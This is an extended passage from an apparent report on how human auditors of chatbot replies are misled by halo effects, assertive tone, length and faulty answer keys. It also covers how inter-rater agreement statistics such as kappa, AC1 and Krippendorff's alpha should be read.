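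Some of the workers who reported false claims may have been right, because putting a text under a new prompt can change what its sentences refer to. "It starts on 20 April" may be true of the festival in the original prompt but false of the one in the new prompt. Self-contradiction is better evidence of a halo, because whether a text contradicts itself seldom depends on the prompt above it. A few workers may have misread the question about self-contradiction as one about contradicting the request, but the form had a separate question for that.

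If the halo effect had influenced every judgment, workers should also have reported more repetition, but they didn't. Perhaps they relied on their overall impression only when checking took effort. Repetition is easy to see, while finding a factual error requires a search and finding a contradiction requires careful comparison. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, judgments of accuracy and coherence are more susceptible to the halo effect than judgments of simpler criteria.

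The mismatch was also extreme. Chatbots seldom stray that far from a request, and the halo effect from an ordinary flaw may be weaker. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, more examples and trained raters would reduce the problem. Training may well help, but precise instructions are less promising because these workers already had instructions for handling a correct but irrelevant text.

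Checking for errors also influenced the overall score. Some workers checked for errors and then rated overall quality, while others gave only the overall rating. In almost every case, the first group's ratings followed the listed errors more closely. An overall verdict given after judging the separate criteria will therefore differ from one given alone.

### Which criteria the Aveiro evaluators merged

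In the Aveiro study, evaluators explained their scores in writing, and the two analysts compared each explanation with the criterion it was meant to support. Some comments under Relevance and Correctness belonged under depth, bias or consistency. Under Groundedness, which concerns facts, evaluators had judged whether the reply was complete. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that evaluators had reduced a detailed list of criteria to a few overall impressions.

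In one example, evaluators rated the relevance of the information in a reply about a train journey. One gave it the lowest score because it contained no timetable, and another gave it a middling score because it lacked times and prices. Both complaints are about completeness, and the information the reply did contain may have been fully relevant.

The form caused some of the confusion. In the first round, the question under "Up-to-dateness" asked whether the reply gave its information "without any indication of the lack of data to obtain the answer", which is unrelated to dates. The analysts recorded that evaluators had confused this criterion with completeness, but anyone who answered the question as printed would have appeared to do so. The question under "Agreement" asked both whether the reply justified its information and whether it avoided contradictions, so a comment about missing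 explanations reasonably answered half of it.

For the second round, the team reworded some questions and removed the names of the criteria from the form. The analysts then listed fewer kinds of confusion. The prompts had also changed, so the new wording may not be the reason.

The study is too small to show how often auditors merge criteria. Its three evaluators and two analysts all belonged to the research team, and the analysts had to infer what evaluators meant from short comments. Both groups also found the workload overwhelming. But the participants were academics who knew the study's purpose, and they still had trouble keeping the criteria apart.

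### Two explanations for a high correlation

Most audits produce only scores, without written explanations. The usual way to compare two sets of scores is to calculate their correlation, which is 1 when they have a perfect rising linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. For HelpSteer2, a dataset large enough to make such figures precise, Wang and colleagues collected ratings of 21,362 replies, two for each prompt, from about 1,000 people in the United States. At least three people rated each reply, and each of them scored its helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness and 0.498 with coherence.

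Helpfulness is the closest match to user intent in that rubric, since the top score requires a reply "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Its correlation with correctness is 0.943, which means that correctness scores account for 89% of the variation in helpfulness scores, and either score adds little information to the other.

One explanation is that the two qualities really go together. False advice seldom helps, and a chatbot that misunderstands a request often gives an answer that is both wrong and useless. The other explanation is the halo effect, in which raters score both qualities according to whether they like the reply. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015), in work on essay marking that *JudgmentBench* (2026) cites, call the first case true halo and the second illusory halo.

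A correlation alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose that in one audit every unhelpful reply contains a false claim, and the auditors score everything correctly. In a second audit, half of the unhelpful replies are entirely true, but the auditors mark them down for accuracy because they dislike them. Both audits could have the same scores, and therefore the same correlation. Someone would have to check the replies for false claims to find out which audit's accuracy scores were wrong.

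The wording of HelpSteer2's rubric explains part of the correlation between correctness and helpfulness. Its correctness scale also covers completeness, and it gives 0 to a reply that is "completely irrelevant to the prompt". Hosking and colleagues told their workers not to count irrelevance as a factual error. If a chatbot answers a question about cherry blossom with an error-free packing list, the list scores 0 for correctness in HelpSteer2 but has no factual error under Hosking's instructions. In HelpSteer2, such a reply must score low on both correctness and helpfulness, even if the halo effect does not influence the rater.

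The lower figure for coherence does not prove that raters judged it independently either, since coherence scores varied so little. They varied more in the first version of the dataset, which *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) described a year earlier. In that version, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounted for 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness. The other three qualities therefore added only about 0.3 percentage points, although coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63.

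That could have happened only if the coherence scores largely duplicated the correctness scores. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 between the two. Only one person rated each reply in that version, so a halo effect is plausible, with the rater's judgment of one criterion influencing the other. But a single model wrote all the replies, and when a model loses track of a question, its reply may well be both incoherent and incorrect.

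Researchers have drawn different conclusions from nearly identical correlations. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a questionnaire about how reliable a chatbot seems, the five scores correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.72, and the researchers concluded that they were related but not redundant. The five criteria for consulting work correlated at 0.45 to 0.74, and those researchers concluded that the rubric was probably measuring two or three things. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports that many of the outside raters' scores for film recommendations reflected one general judgement of quality, and attributes this to a pronounced halo effect. A halo effect may well be the reason, but the scores could also have risen and fallen together because good recommenders are good in several ways at once.

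### Changing one quality at a time

A researcher can separate the two explanations by taking a good reply, damaging one quality while leaving the others intact, and showing each version to different auditors who don't know what has changed. The original reply to the traveller might be "Kyoto's blossom will be over by mid-May. Spring comes later in the far north, so trees flower later there. Kyoto became the capital in 794."

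| Change | Score that should fall |
|---|---|
| Replace 794 with 1894 | Accuracy |
| Replace "Spring comes later" with "Fewer people live" | Coherence |
| Show the reply to someone who asked about ski resorts | Intent |

After the second change, every statement is still true, but the reason no longer supports the conclusion. If auditors also give the reply a lower accuracy score, the cause can't be a loss of factual accuracy. The mismatched-reply test used the change in the last row.

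The method can't always damage one quality alone, because the qualities depend on each other. Changing the reply to say that the blossom in the far north comes in August would make it both false and useless, so both scores ought to fall. Experiments that test accuracy alone therefore have to alter facts that don't matter to the user, and these errors may produce a weaker halo effect than errors that would ruin the trip.

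Recent experiments of this kind have mostly tested models as raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model assess business models, with one sentence added to the prompt saying that a well-known investor or entrepreneur backed one option. The famous names shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. The researchers also tried an unknown name as a control. In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026), philosophical wording raised a model judge's scores for substance, but the apparent gain did not show up when the researchers ran the code.

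Other experiments keep the reply fixed and change the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that model judges usually kept their verdict even when the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria are in the same prompt. None of this shows how strongly a human auditor would react, but the design would be easy to use with people. An audit could include a few altered replies in its ordinary sample.

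### When two scores count as two measurements

Psychologists have a stricter test, named after Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, for scores that are supposed to measure different qualities. It requires measuring each quality with at least two methods. Scores for the same quality should agree across methods, and they should agree more closely than scores for different qualities do, even when those come from the same method. The comparison with scores from the same method matters most for the halo effect, because a halo makes one rater's scores for different qualities look alike.

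A chatbot audit could measure accuracy with both auditors' ratings and a claim-by-claim check, and intent with both auditors' ratings and users' ratings. If the accuracy ratings correlated at 0.5 with the claim checks but at 0.8 with the same auditors' intent ratings, the accuracy ratings would reflect the auditors' overall opinion of a reply more than its factual accuracy.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the test to six personality traits of simulated users. Of 360 sets of comparisons, 68% met all the requirements. Respectfulness and emotional volatility always met them, but creative imagination passed the comparison within one method only 18% of the time. Some scores in a rubric can therefore be separate measurements while others aren't, and an audit could use this test to report which ones are separate.

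Designers can also try to separate the criteria from the start. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives a model judge a prompt that covers only coherence. The prompt tells the judge to count contradictions between invented facts, but not to penalise those facts merely for being wrong. The researchers rescored 960 replies with this prompt and replaced the original coherence scores. Human auditors could use the same wording, though the crowd workers in the mismatched-reply test had a similar instruction and still let irrelevance affect their other answers.

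A stronger measure is to limit what each auditor sees. An accuracy auditor who receives only a list of claims, without the reply or the prompt, can't form an impression of the reply. But someone has to read the whole conversation to write the list, and how they word the claims can determine the score, as it did for the blossom festivals.

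## The mistakes auditors make: errors overlooked and errors wrongly charged

Most auditors see the whole reply, not just a list of its claims. They can tell within seconds whether the reply is clear, detailed and confident, but may need an hour to find out whether it is true. When time is short, they tend to judge the facts by the style and so overlook errors. They can also mark a correct claim as wrong, often because their own information is wrong or incomplete.

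### The cost of checking a fact

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked online raters whether sentences from replies by Google's Gemini were accurate, and let them search the web. In the first round, raters checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, a 20-sentence reply would take 48 minutes. A single rater's verdict still matched the reference label only 75% of the time.

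Few audits allow that much time. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers 60 pence to check two replies for a list of errors, and reported median pay of over £13 an hour across their experiments. If that rate held for the error checks, the typical worker spent less than three minutes on the two replies together, although the instructions asked workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

The researchers expected workers to take shortcuts. Workers can notice fluency and difficult vocabulary on a first reading, so they are more likely to rely on these than on facts they have to look up. An auditor can see at once that the Japan reply is friendly and detailed, but has to check three festival calendars to learn that none of the festivals falls within the trip.

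### Missed errors in assertive replies

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a reply's tone affects how many errors workers notice. They put an instruction before some prompts, telling five models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Workers saw the 1,500 replies but not the instructions. One group marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex each reply was. The researchers then labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

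The table shows the share of replies in which each group found a factual error, leaving out replies that refused the request.

| Instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported too few errors in all three sets of replies, and the gap between their rate and the researchers' widened as the tone became more assertive. For the assertive replies, they reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. An audit that relied on these workers would have ranked the three sets in reverse order of accuracy.

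The cautious replies contained fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but workers reported more errors in them than in any other set.

The researchers' own rates are rough because each row covers only 48 to 59 replies. The gap between 20.3% and 24.6%, for example, is 12 errors in 59 replies against 14 in 57. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Still, these weaknesses would not easily explain why the crowd's rate fell by two thirds from the cautious to the assertive replies while the researchers' rate doubled.

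Workers also overlooked repetition, which requires no search, so the effort of checking cannot be the whole explanation either. They reported repetition in 1.2% of the assertive replies, while the researchers reported it in 10.5%. In the mismatched-reply test, putting a text under the wrong prompt had not affected reports of repetition, so a confident tone may influence judgments that a poor first impression does not.

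### How much a factual error lowers the overall score

Many audits collect only an overall score, assuming that raters will deduct points for whatever is wrong. In their earlier experiment with 900 texts, Hosking and colleagues examined what raters deducted points for. One group of workers marked ten types of error, while another rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by any standards they liked. The researchers then used lasso regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score when the others stayed the same. This method sets the weakest effects to zero.

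Six of the ten error types lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones. The other four types occurred in less than 1% of texts, so the experiment could not show whether raters minded them.

Raters can't deduct points for errors they don't notice, so these results don't necessarily show that people care more about getting an answer than about getting a true one. Suppose every rater who spots a false claim deducts a full point, but only one rater in five spots it. The average deduction would be 0.2 points. Nearly every rater would notice a refusal and deduct for it. The labels in the regression also came from crowd workers, who probably missed many of the factual errors, and missing labels tend to make an effect look smaller than it is. Whatever the reason, a chatbot could gain more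 on such scores by answering every request than by getting its facts right.

Assertiveness, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality in the tone experiment. Different workers rated the two, so the correlation can't come from one person liking a reply and scoring it high on both. It may partly reflect real quality, since a model that gives good answers may also write more assertively.

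Replies written under hidden instructions to be cautious received the lowest quality ratings, which is some evidence that tone itself affects ratings. But the instruction to be cautious also changed the content. When a user asked for a sloe gin recipe, one reply included a disclaimer about limited knowledge of sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater has good reason to mark that down, whatever its tone. A cleaner experiment would change the tone and keep every claim the same.

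### Programmers and ChatGPT's wrong answers

Programmers can test an answer by running the code, which should make errors easier to find. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked 12 people with programming experience, mostly students, to rate answers to real questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. For each question, participants rated one answer by ChatGPT and one by a human programmer. They had 20 minutes and could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

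ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong. Participants got through about five questions each and failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They often missed errors when checking meant running code or reading long documentation. They still rated the human answers higher for correctness, with an average of 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's.

In interviews afterwards, seven participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, though with only 12 participants they could easily have missed one.

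This version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, is long obsolete. The researchers' own analysis found incorrect information in 52% of its answers to 517 questions. Current chatbots make far fewer programming errors, but if the remaining errors are subtler, auditors may miss a larger share of them.

### Length, citations and warmth

Raters may also mistake length for quality. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, quality ratings rose with text length until repetition became a problem. Longer texts may contain more useful information, but Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer answers increased users' trust even when they were less accurate. Phrases such as "I am sure" had a similar effect.

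Oliveira and colleagues give examples of the Aveiro evaluators relying on length and citations. The chatbots' replies to one question, about a bus passenger's rights after a delay, ranged from 386 to 1,551 words. Gemini wrote the longest reply, and evaluators did not always criticise its many references, even though its quality did not match its length. Evaluators also gave some replies good marks despite poor or inaccessible sources. When Gemini correctly stated that a UNESCO charter did not exist but then speculated about changes in UNESCO's work, no evaluator objected. But this evidence comes from three people, and nobody varied the number of citations while keeping the rest of a reply the same.

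A friendly tone can have a similar effect. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot than with a less warm one, specifically when the chatbot was wrong. Although 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, some of those who trusted chatbots most asked the same chatbot to confirm its own answer. An audit should therefore record which source the auditor relied on for each verdict, because the number of searches is a poor measure of how well anyone checked.

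### Help from an AI checker

If auditors miss errors because checking is slow, software that does some of the checking might help. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a confidence score. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, its verdicts matched the reference labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

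The model was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, while the majority vote of several human raters was right on 71.3%. The researchers then showed new groups of raters different parts of the model's output for such sentences. The table splits individual raters' accuracy by whether the model's verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
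| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

The model's verdicts and reasoning produced no significant gain overall, because they helped most when they were right and did most harm when they were wrong. Many raters followed the verdicts even though the interface had warned them that a verdict could be wrong. Search results and quotations shown alone helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a page can contain the right answer even if the model draws the wrong conclusion from it.

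In the most accurate arrangement, the model judged the sentences on which it was confident, and people who could see its quotations judged the rest by majority vote. Together they were right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% for people without help.

In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than giving them no help. An audit team that tests such a tool on new recruits should therefore test it again a few months later.

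*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar danger in AI explanations. Participants read AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found, and decided whether each answer was correct. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by a language model.

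Participants who saw the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged about as accurately. Explanations also saved time, but participants who relied on them caught fewer errors. The problem seemed worse for complex answers, where the full article may be the safest choice.

This experiment tested faithfulness to an article, which is easier to check than accuracy about the world. Irons and colleagues also told the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model told to look for faults might mislead people less.

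Both experiments support using tools that find evidence and leave the verdict to the auditor. If an audit uses AI verdicts, auditors can record their own first. Earlier research that Jain and colleagues review suggests this can reduce over-reliance.

### What raters' written reasons reveal

Another safeguard is to ask raters to explain their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released more of the HelpSteer2 data. After scoring the two replies to a prompt, the raters had also chosen the one they preferred and written down why. Even if such reasons usually concern facts and seldom mention style, style may still have influenced the choices.

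That conclusion assumes that raters know what influenced them. An assertive tone can make a reply seem more accurate, and a rater misled this way will honestly write "more accurate" as the reason, even though the actual influence was style.

The order of the replies could also influence raters without appearing in the reasons they give. Raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or that the reply raters read last made a stronger impression.

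Raters who prefer longer replies may also attribute their judgments to something else. One evaluator in the Aveiro study complained that the data was "not fully justified as the response is too brief", though Oliveira and colleagues considered the reply clear and complete. The programmers who blamed their lack of expertise may also have been wrong about the cause, since the data showed no such link.

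Hosking and colleagues likewise doubt that raters can fully reveal their biases by explaining themselves. Experiments that change one feature of a reply are better evidence of what influences a rater. Written reasons are more useful for checking the verdict. If a rater writes that the festival starts on a different date, someone else can look up the date, whether or not it determined the rater's score.

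### Correct answers marked wrong

Raters who look for errors sometimes report ones that aren't there, as some workers probably did in the mismatched-reply test. Oliveira and colleagues describe an evaluator who criticised a reply for naming only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question had asked for one. An auditor's general knowledge can also mislead. Someone who believes all of Japan's cherry trees flower by April would wrongly reject a true statement about mid-May blossom in the far north.

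An expert's answer key reduces this risk but does not remove it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 right.

The model's first score was lower because the team had initially marked several more of its answers as wrong. The team then asked the specialists to look again, and the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they had corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every one of these cases.

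Faulty answer keys are common in physics tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six widely used tests. In four of them, the physicists checked all 250 questions on which grading software had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Cause of the rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 143 |
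| Software failed to recognise a correct answer | 95 |
| The model was wrong | 12 |

Some faulty questions had no single right answer, so a fault in the question does not prove that the model's answer was right. One question in another test omitted a convention, and the two standard choices gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

The software made simpler mistakes. It gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A human auditor who knew some algebra would probably have noticed, but people can make similar mistakes with words. If the key gives a festival's date as 25 April 2026, a hurried auditor might reject "the last Saturday in April", which is the same day.

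Rechecking only the rejected answers introduces its own bias. In those four tests, the physicists could find answers the software had wrongly rejected but not those it had wrongly accepted, so their corrections tended to raise the score. This matters more for yes-or-no questions, where the key and the chatbot can easily share a mistake, than for calculations with long numerical answers, where two people or programs are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance. Auditors can guard against this bias by also rechecking a random sample of accepted answers.

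### Replies beyond the auditor's competence

The more reliable a chatbot is, the more a faulty answer key distorts an audit of it. Suppose the key is right on 95% of 1,000 questions, the chatbot is no more likely to be wrong where the key is wrong than elsewhere, and the two never give the same wrong answer.

| Chatbot's true accuracy | Accuracy the audit reports | Errors charged | Charged although the chatbot was right |
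|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 430 | 30 (7%) |
| 80% | 76% | 240 | 40 (17%) |
| 98% | 93% | 69 | 49 (71%) |

With the same key, almost every charge against the weakest chatbot is fair, but most charges against the strongest are false. An auditor working without a written key has the same problem if the chatbot is more reliable on the subject than the auditor is. The reference labels in the experiment by Jain and colleagues came from human raters, so some of the fact-checking model's apparent errors could have been errors in those labels.

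When a reliable chatbot and an auditor disagree, the auditor should therefore record a disagreement and look for further evidence before calling it an error. Asking the chatbot to defend its answer is a poor way to settle this, because people tend to accept explanations of wrong answers too. Better checks, which don't depend on how persuasive anyone is, include repeating a calculation by another method, running the code or consulting the festival's official calendar. A second expert can also compare the two answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

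Sometimes no such check is available, and the auditor needs a way to say so. Jain and colleagues let raters answer that they could not confidently assess a sentence, but counted that answer as a mistake when calculating accuracy. This favours guessing, just as scoring chatbots on accuracy alone does. Leaving the replies that auditors could not assess out of the error rate is also risky, because they may well be the hardest in the sample.

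Audit results are more informative when they include the number of replies the auditor could not judge. If an auditor finds errors in 10 of 200 replies and cannot judge another 30, the share of replies with errors could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, even if all the auditor's verdicts are correct.

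## Why raters of the same reply disagree

Many audits have several people judge each reply and then publish a figure for how closely they agreed. Raters who agree can all be wrong, for example if they all missed the same false claim. When raters often disagree, some of them are wrong or they are judging by different standards. But the usual statistics can give a very low figure even for raters who hardly ever disagree.

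### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

Two raters who label replies at random will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of replies on which raters would be expected to agree if they assigned labels at random, with each rater using each label as often as they actually did. If two raters judge the same 100 replies and each calls 96 of them coherent, they would be expected to agree on about 92 by chance.

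| | Second rater: coherent | Second rater: incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: coherent | 92 | 4 |
| First rater: incoherent | 4 | 0 |

If two raters each call 96 of 100 replies coherent, they might agree on 92 of them. By chance they would agree on a proportion of 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.923, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about −0.04, slightly worse than chance. If each rater had called 50 replies coherent and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84.

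*Whose Safety?* (2026) traces this paradox to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti, and reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of replies that the raters call coherent. Here p is 0.96, so the estimate is 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.077, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077), or about 0.91.

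Kappa is so low because, as the table shows, the raters called eight replies incoherent between them and agreed on none of them. If the audit's purpose is to find incoherent replies, neither rater's labels support the other's, so 0.91 is not simply a corrected kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports a similar warning from Vach and Gerke that AC1 cannot simply replace kappa, because it assumes a different model of chance. Publishing the four counts would show readers both the high overall agreement and the lack of agreement on incoherent replies.

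### Criteria that almost every reply passes

The paradox matters most for criteria such as coherence, which most chatbot replies now pass. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave the same score for one aspect of conversation quality 97% of the time, but kappa was −0.01.

Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle any number of raters and missing scores, can also be low even when raters agree on most replies. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three raters scored 100 replies from 1 to 5. Faithfulness had a mean of 4.78 and an alpha of 0.01, while relevance had a mean of 4.18 and an alpha of 0.50. The paper calls the faithfulness alpha an artefact, wrongly arguing that even perfectly consistent raters would get an alpha of about zero if nearly every reply got the same rating. Alpha would have been 1 if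 the raters had also agreed about the few lower scores. The low alpha is weak evidence about most of the replies, but it does show that the raters disagreed about which ones were faulty.

The choice of statistic can reverse the order of the criteria. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters at Amazon judged each of 5,364 replies.

| Criterion | All three raters agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
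|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 90% | 0.31 |
| Sound reasoning | 87% | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 |
| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 |

Of the study's six criteria, helpfulness and completeness had the lowest raw agreement but the highest alpha. Raw agreement also depends on the number of options. Raters had three for correctness and seven for helpfulness, so they had more ways to differ about helpfulness.

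Many papers don't report what readers need to make this comparison. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular failings, so the share across the field may differ.

### How HelpSteer2's agreement rose

The figures for HelpSteer2 show how far a team can raise agreement between raters. Its raters scored replies from 0 to 4, and Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference.

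| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 |
| In the published data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 |

Clearer rules account for part of the rise. Wang and colleagues settled cases that the guidelines had left open, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns and how to score helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.

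The team also changed which scores counted. Three people rated each reply, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team then kept only the three sets of scores that were closest together. The company that supplied the raters removed work by people who often disagreed with the others. The team also dropped about 10% of the replies because raters still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. In all, the published data leaves out about half of the ratings.

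Keeping the closest scores raises agreement even among raters with no skill at all. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three of them will always match, so keeping those three produces perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 must have been much weaker, because the scale had five points and only about a fifth of the replies had five raters. (The average was 3.41 raters per reply.)

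The change from the middle row to the last comes only from the final round of discarding scores, which produced about a quarter of the total rise for helpfulness and correctness. The middle row reflects both clearer rules and discarded scores, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

Discarding outlying scores can also remove those of the raters who were right. Suppose three people give the Japan reply 4, 3 and 0 for helpfulness, and the two extra raters give it 4 and 1. Keeping only the closest three scores (4, 4 and 3) raises the mean from 2.4 to 3.7 and drops the scores of the two people who noticed that the festivals would be over.

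Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored the discarded ratings in *Diverging Preferences*. They compared the helpfulness scores each rater gave the two replies to a prompt, and found that raters favoured different replies in 24% of pairs. Kappa for these preferences was 0.389. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.791, because a difference between two scores contains the errors in both, but it is a better guide to how much new raters would disagree about which reply is better.

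Agreement on coherence remained far below agreement on helpfulness and correctness, and the lack of variation in coherence scores explains much of the gap. Their standard deviation was 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that two raters typically differed by a little under one point on either criterion. That difference lowers kappa more for coherence because the replies themselves varied less in coherence. Agreement on coherence can be higher in other samples, such as *T1-Bench* (2026), where alpha over 60 conversations was 0.69 for coherence and 0.66 for helpfulness.

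### Conflicting results on factual accuracy

Among the ten types of error that Hosking and colleagues studied, raters agreed least about factual errors, with an AC1 of 0.64, even though they can look facts up. They agreed most about refusals, with an AC1 of 0.94.

In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had pairs of raters label 100 chatbot conversations in each of four languages. The two raters agreed 94% to 96% of the time on whether a conversation contained a factual error. Agreement on incoherence ranged from 68% in Portuguese to 95% in French.

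The studies' use of different statistics does not explain the gap. On a yes-or-no question, an AC1 of 0.64 means that two raters agreed on about 73% to 82% of the texts, depending on how often they reported errors. Both figures are well below 94%. *MEDAL* also reports alpha, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 for factual errors but only 0.24 to 0.59 for incoherence.

The rarity of errors doesn't explain the agreement either. Raters who pass nearly everything will nearly always agree, but alpha would be close to zero unless they also agreed about the few errors. The figures in *MEDAL* imply that each rater found factual errors in roughly 11% to 20% of conversations, and usually in the same ones.

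Hosking's crowd workers seem to have each found different errors. To disagree as much as they did, they must have reported factual errors in at least 14% of the texts on average. When the researchers combined the workers' answers, mostly by majority, the rate was only 4% to 8% for each source of texts, so many of the reports must have come from one worker alone.

That leaves differences in the task and the raters. *MEDAL*'s raters were language professionals with experience of such work, and they judged casual conversations with short replies. Hosking's workers had to check whole news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Both groups could look facts up, but *MEDAL*'s raters had fewer claims to check.

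*MEDAL* may also have contained easier errors. It included many conversations because a language model, GPT-4.1, had detected a problem in them, so hard-to-detect errors were less likely to be included. High agreement in *MEDAL* is therefore weak evidence that raters would agree about a subtle mistake in a long reply. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters.

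In an earlier project, *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) gave raters the easier job of checking GPT-4's labels for problems in dialogues written by another model. The raters accepted 86% of the labels as correct on average, and mean kappa was 0.359. At that acceptance rate, this kappa implies raw agreement of about 85%.

Some labels were open to dispute. In one dialogue, a woman doubts she can find a new job that pays as much as her current one, then says her current job doesn't pay well. GPT-4 called this a contradiction, but both statements can be true.

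A second group of raters scored replies from 1 to 5, then saw GPT-4's list of problems and could change their scores. The average correlation between each rater and the group's mean rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The raters may have noticed real faults they had missed. But a shared hint will bring raters' scores closer together even if the hint is wrong, so the increase doesn't show that the scores became more accurate.

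### Four causes of disagreement

An agreement figure doesn't reveal why raters differ, and the remedy depends on the reason.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | A rater skips the message that moves the trip to mid-May, and passes the blossom festivals. | Have the rater look again |
| An unclear rule | A reply conflicts with an earlier turn. One rater calls it incoherent, and another judges only the latest reply. | Rewrite the rubric |
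| Missing knowledge | A chatbot recommends the weather app Dark Sky, and only one rater knows that it has closed. | Find evidence |
| A different standard | One psychiatrist expects a reply to state that it comes from an AI. Another is satisfied if it suggests professional help. | Decide which standard applies, or report both |

Asking raters the same question twice can reveal careless answers. If raters repeat their own answers but differ from one another, carelessness is not the main reason they disagree. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes an audit in which raters answered five questions twice, so that the researchers could check each person's consistency. Kappa between different raters was highest for completeness, at 0.63, and lowest for relevance, clarity of structure and staying within scope, at 0.12 to 0.27.

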